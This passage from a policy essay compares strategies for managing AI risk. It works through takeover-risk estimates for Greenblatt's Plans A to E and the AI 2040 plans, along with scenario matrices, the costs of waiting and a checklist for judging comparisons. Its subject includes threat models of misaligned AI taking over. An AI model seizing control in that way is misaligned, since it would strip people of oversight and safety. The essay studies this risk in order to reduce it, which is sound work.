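The ranking depends on what follows a strategy's failure as well as on its chance of success. If a government could return to light-touch regulation, which scores 10, after a halt failed, the halt would need only a 40% chance of success to beat a threat that always worked. If failure led to the worst possible score of 12, the halt would need a 57% chance. That worst case is more plausible for a deal that lets compute build up. Tom Davidson raises this objection in Forethought's essay on Plan A.

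*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends identifying which routes to success depend on the fewest conditions, and interprets Barnett and Scher's report as showing that a halt depends on the fewest. Counting conditions is a useful start, but some are much harder to meet than others. A plan with six conditions, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has a 26% chance of meeting them all, while a plan with two conditions, each 40% likely, has a 16% chance. A halt needs the United States and China to agree and keep agreeing, which could be harder than meeting several easier conditions combined.

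### Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk

Probabilities avoid some of the problems with Low, Mid and High. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover under five plans that need progressively less political will. The probabilities of the plans in the table are those a critic used in an online discussion of the post.

| Plan | Time or effort for safety | Takeover risk | Probability of the plan | Contribution to total risk |
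|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About ten years, through strong international cooperation | 7% | 5% | 0.35% |
| B | One to three years, secured by the US government | 13% | 10% | 1.3% |
| C | Two to nine months, from the leading company's own lead | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | 75% | 15% | 11.25% |
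| **Total** | | | **100%** | **About 38%** |

Plans D and E account for more than four-fifths of the total risk. Moving ten percentage points of probability from D to C would reduce the total by 2.5 points (0.10 × (45 − 20)), from D to B by 3.2, and from D to A by 3.8. Moving ten points from E to D would reduce it by 3. On these figures, persuading a reckless company to make a small effort on safety would reduce risk more than persuading a company already at that level to use its lead for safety.

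Moving from Plan D to Plan A is about one and a half times as valuable as moving from D to C. If a campaigner finds the move to A more than one and a half times as hard, effort spent on C will reduce the risk more. This supports the post's advice to concentrate on Plans C and D, but the advice depends on the risk estimates. If the risk under Plan C were 35% instead of 20%, shifting ten percentage points of probability from D to C would reduce the overall risk by only one point, and the same shift to A would reduce it by almost four times as much.

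Plans C, D and E could all happen under light-touch regulation, since each depends on what companies choose to do. Their risks run from 20% to 75%, a much wider range than the gap between Plans A and C. The single High rating for light-touch regulation covers very different levels of risk, and a government that kept the strategy could still reduce the risk substantially by getting companies to behave better.

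These estimates cover only loss of control. Plan B's takeover risk is seven percentage points lower than Plan C's, but Plan C would be safer overall if securing the American lead added more than seven points to the risk of an equally catastrophic war. The 38% total also leaves out misuse and lock-in.

### *AI 2040*'s comparison

*AI 2040* compares its own plans in a supplement. Hamamoto (2026) reports the figures in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide from a Japanese consulting firm. The plan letters do not mean quite the same as Greenblatt's. Plan B here involves sabotaging China's AI programme, and Plan C+ adds domestic regulation to Plan C. Takeoff is the time from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

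| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
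| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: stop frontier development for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Included under "Other" |

Eli Lifland, one of the writers, made the estimates of takeoff and outcomes. They cover better and worse ways of carrying out each plan, starting in early 2029. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The last column gives the range among five of the writers, all of whom think Plan D is the most likely.

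Lifland estimates that Plan A would allow a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D, and would give safety researchers 200,000 times as much compute. The estimated chance of avoiding takeover still rises only to 72%, so even the plan's supporters do not expect time and money to solve the problem reliably.

A ranking based only on takeover risk would also miss outcomes in which humanity keeps control of AI but does not get a great future. If a great future requires avoiding takeover, the chance of such an outcome under Plan A is 30%. For instance, a few people could seize power, or a war could do terrible damage.

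The writers disagree much more about racing than about their own plan. Their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% for Plan A, and from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) for Plan D. Choosing A over D would therefore raise that chance by at least 15 percentage points by Greenblatt's estimate and at least 60 by Kokotajlo's, so Kokotajlo has reason to accept much greater sacrifices for Plan A than Greenblatt does.

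Lifland's figures can also show the value of a fallback. Suppose a government can be sure of Plan C+, with its 45% chance of avoiding takeover, or can try to negotiate Plan A. If a failed negotiation leads to Plan D, trying is better only when the chance of a deal, *p*, is above 43% (0.25 + 0.47*p* > 0.45). If failure leads to Plan C instead, a chance above 16% is enough (0.40 + 0.32*p* > 0.45). Alexander makes the same point in *Against SURA* (2026) without the arithmetic.

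Plan S is the closest to Barnett and Scher's halt, so the lack of estimates for it matters. Hamamoto reports that the writers think it might be better than Plan A, but expect even a well-run shutdown to collapse within about a decade. By then, alignment research would have made less progress because researchers would have had no better models to study. The choice between A and S depends mainly on how long a deal could last and how hard alignment is. Plan S would look better if alignment took 30 years and a deal could last that long, but if a deal would last only ten years, Plan A would at least make use of that time.

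Lifland helped write Plan A, which ranks first in the comparison, and this is a reason for caution. Its writers also worked it out in far more detail than the other plans. This could bias the comparison in its favor if they became attached to it, or against it if they found faults that remain hidden in the others. Larsen wants other people to write equally detailed scenarios for competing plans, which would help correct both biases.

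### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo can state their disagreement as numbers, but governments often face deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how their choices would affect the outcome. A government can still ask which conditions would make each strategy the right one.

| If this turns out to be true | It favours | Main reason |
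|---|---|---|
| Alignment will take decades | Coordinated halt | The other strategies leave too little time |
| Inspectors can find hidden AI projects | Coordinated halt | Cheating becomes less attractive |
| The final push to superintelligence is slow and visible | Threat of sabotage | Rivals have time to respond |
| One country can secure a lead of two years or more | State-led project | It can spend part of the lead on safety |
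| Defence keeps up with attack, including in biology | Light-touch regulation | Wide access to AI does less harm |
| AI's effects spread slowly through society | Light-touch regulation | Institutions have time to adapt |

Several of these could be true at once. If alignment takes decades but inspectors cannot find hidden projects, a halt is more necessary but less likely to work. In that case, no strategy is safe, and better verification methods become especially valuable.

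RAND's September 2026 paper names five uncertainties that affect the choice. It recommends a strategy called Freedom of Action, which keeps options open instead of committing the United States to one archetype.

Others would choose now. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, describes three camps. Sprinters think AGI is imminent and very disruptive, marathoners expect AI to spread selectively from sector to sector, and sceptics compare the AI boom to the dot-com bubble. Webster thinks near-term American strategy should follow one camp, and that if the sprinters are right, the US should go all-out for AGI. But a country could agree with the sprinters about timing and still prefer a halt, because a short timeline also leaves less time to make AI safe.

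*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs magazine essay republished by the website Kritik Bakis, covers more possibilities. It describes eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or hit limits, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The table shows the first five, and the text below it explains the probabilities in the last column.

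| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China | Suggested American policy | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls; seek mutual restraint, though it would be fragile | 5% |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down for safety and build other countries' trust | 13% |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, build resilience and cooperate against proliferation | 13% |
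| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Holding back becomes more attractive, though a rival might race in secret | 29% |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Steady research spending and long-term industrial policy | 4% |

The probabilities come from invented assumptions: a 60% chance of superintelligence, a 70% chance that catching up is easy and a 30% chance that China races. If these are independent, World Four has a probability of about 29% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7) and World One, the world that best suits a state-led project, has about 5%. A government should not ignore World One, because a mistake there could be disastrous, but it would need a good reason to build its whole strategy around that world.

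In December 2026, the world looks most like Four, since AI is improving quickly, Chinese developers are close behind, and it isn't clear that China is racing for superintelligence. Stopping smuggling and distillation could make catching up harder and move the world towards Two.

China's behaviour also depends on American choices, so the probabilities are not independent. The Foreign Affairs essay predicts that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first. An American crash programme might have the same effect much earlier. The United States could bring about World One by starting such a programme to prepare for it.

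The method also becomes harder to manage as questions are added, because each yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds, and six would give 64. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), starts with six critical uncertainties but develops only five scenarios, using research and expert judgement to choose coherent combinations. This keeps the exercise manageable, but a strategy can look robust merely because nobody chose a scenario in which it fails.

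### What waiting costs

Keeping options open makes sense only while those options remain feasible. Suppose a government thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, a successful halt would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 30 points. If it is easy, the halt would only delay AI's benefits, which the government counts as a loss of 5 points. A halt attempted today has a 40% chance of success, so it is worth 5 points on average (0.4 × (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 5)).

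If the government waits until it knows whether alignment is hard, it can avoid an unnecessary halt. Waiting is worth 15 points multiplied by the chance that a later halt would succeed, and it is the better choice only if that chance is above one third. A fall from 40% to one third would cancel the whole benefit of learning the answer. The numbers are invented, and the calculation does not include the possibility of a disaster during the wait.

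The best argument for the off switch that Barnett and Scher propose is that preparing for a halt improves both choices by making success more likely. They argue that being able to monitor and restrict dangerous AI would also help against terrorism, whatever people think about misaligned AI. They list emergency planning and security for algorithmic secrets as useful in all four of their scenarios.

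Mazarr and Agachi also look for "no-regret steps", but few measures fully qualify. Stronger security for model weights helps prevent misuse and supports both a halt and a state-led project, but it makes the threat of sabotage harder to carry out. Better defences for hospitals come closer, since their main drawback is the expense.

Lifland's comparison assumes that governments begin their chosen plan in early 2029, which may be too late by the AI Futures Project's current forecasts. Hamamoto reports that in September 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. The group shortened its forecasts further in November, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless the plans begin sooner, their estimated chances of success should be lower.

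### The order of strategies

A government can switch from one strategy to another, but some switches are much easier to make than to reverse. It can end a halt in a day by restarting its country's data centres, but moving from a race to a halt could take years.

Light-touch regulation keeps most options open for now, because the government could still take over development or negotiate a halt later. Over time, however, a halt becomes harder to verify and the government gains more reason to take control. A government that stays with light-touch regulation and makes no preparations is therefore drifting towards a state-led project, even if no official has chosen one.

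A state-led project could make a halt easier to arrange at home but harder for China to accept, because China would have to believe that a project set up to dominate it had changed its purpose. Barnett and Scher want research on how the leaders of such a project would recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous. The leaders need an answer before the project starts, when they have less to lose by agreeing to stop.

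Either of these strategies can lead to threats of sabotage without anyone planning them, if rivals become alarmed and the projects are easy to disrupt. Barnett and Scher suggest that the monitoring needed to keep the threats stable might eventually resemble an international off switch. Promises not to attack, or to share AI's benefits, could help turn the threats into an agreement. This is one of the few ways a dangerous strategy might lead to a safer one. An agreement becomes much less likely if anyone carries out a threat, because the victim will probably shut out the observers it would need.

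A slowdown could also turn into a full stop. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. Starting with Plan S instead would let governments restart development once they understood AI better, with less compute built up by then. But a full stop is harder to win support for at the start, and governments might never agree on when to end it.

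A government that has not chosen between these strategies would restrict AI least by starting with chip tracking, security and incident reporting, then limiting domestic development, and then seeking a verified agreement. It can stop at any point if AI turns out to be less dangerous than feared. This order is risky if AI improves faster than the government can act, because the domestic limits might reduce its lead before any agreement is ready. The government should therefore decide in advance what evidence would make it skip straight to emergency negotiations with its rivals.

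### A checklist for published comparisons

These questions apply to any comparison of AI strategies, whichever strategy it favours:

- **Whose judgement is it?** Find out whether the ratings come from one writer, several experts or a model, and whether the people who made them also designed the winning strategy.
- **Are the options equally detailed?** Astral Codex Ten offers Plan A as a minimum standard for judging other proposals. A rival plan should at least explain how it would work year by year and where it would end.
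- **Is anything missing?** Look for absent dangers, delayed benefits and strategies that nobody included.
- **Does the comparison count anything twice?** Look for causes, such as an arms race, scored alongside the dangers they lead to.
- **Does one strategy dominate?** If it does, find the smallest change to a rating that would end its dominance. If none does, find the weights at which the order changes.
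- **Does every strategy face the same test of feasibility?** A comparison is unfair if it asks whether a halt would hold but assumes that sabotage would work.
- **What follows failure?** A plan with poor odds may be worth trying if the fallback is good, and a plan with better odds may not be if failure is disastrous.
- **When does the plan start?** An estimate for a plan that begins in 2029 may be worth little if dangerous AI arrives in 2028.
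- **Would the order survive different beliefs about the world?** Check at least how hard alignment is, how quickly rivals catch up and whether inspectors can find a covert project.
- **What could the government do next?** Check which other strategies would still be available two years later, and what evidence should make the government switch.
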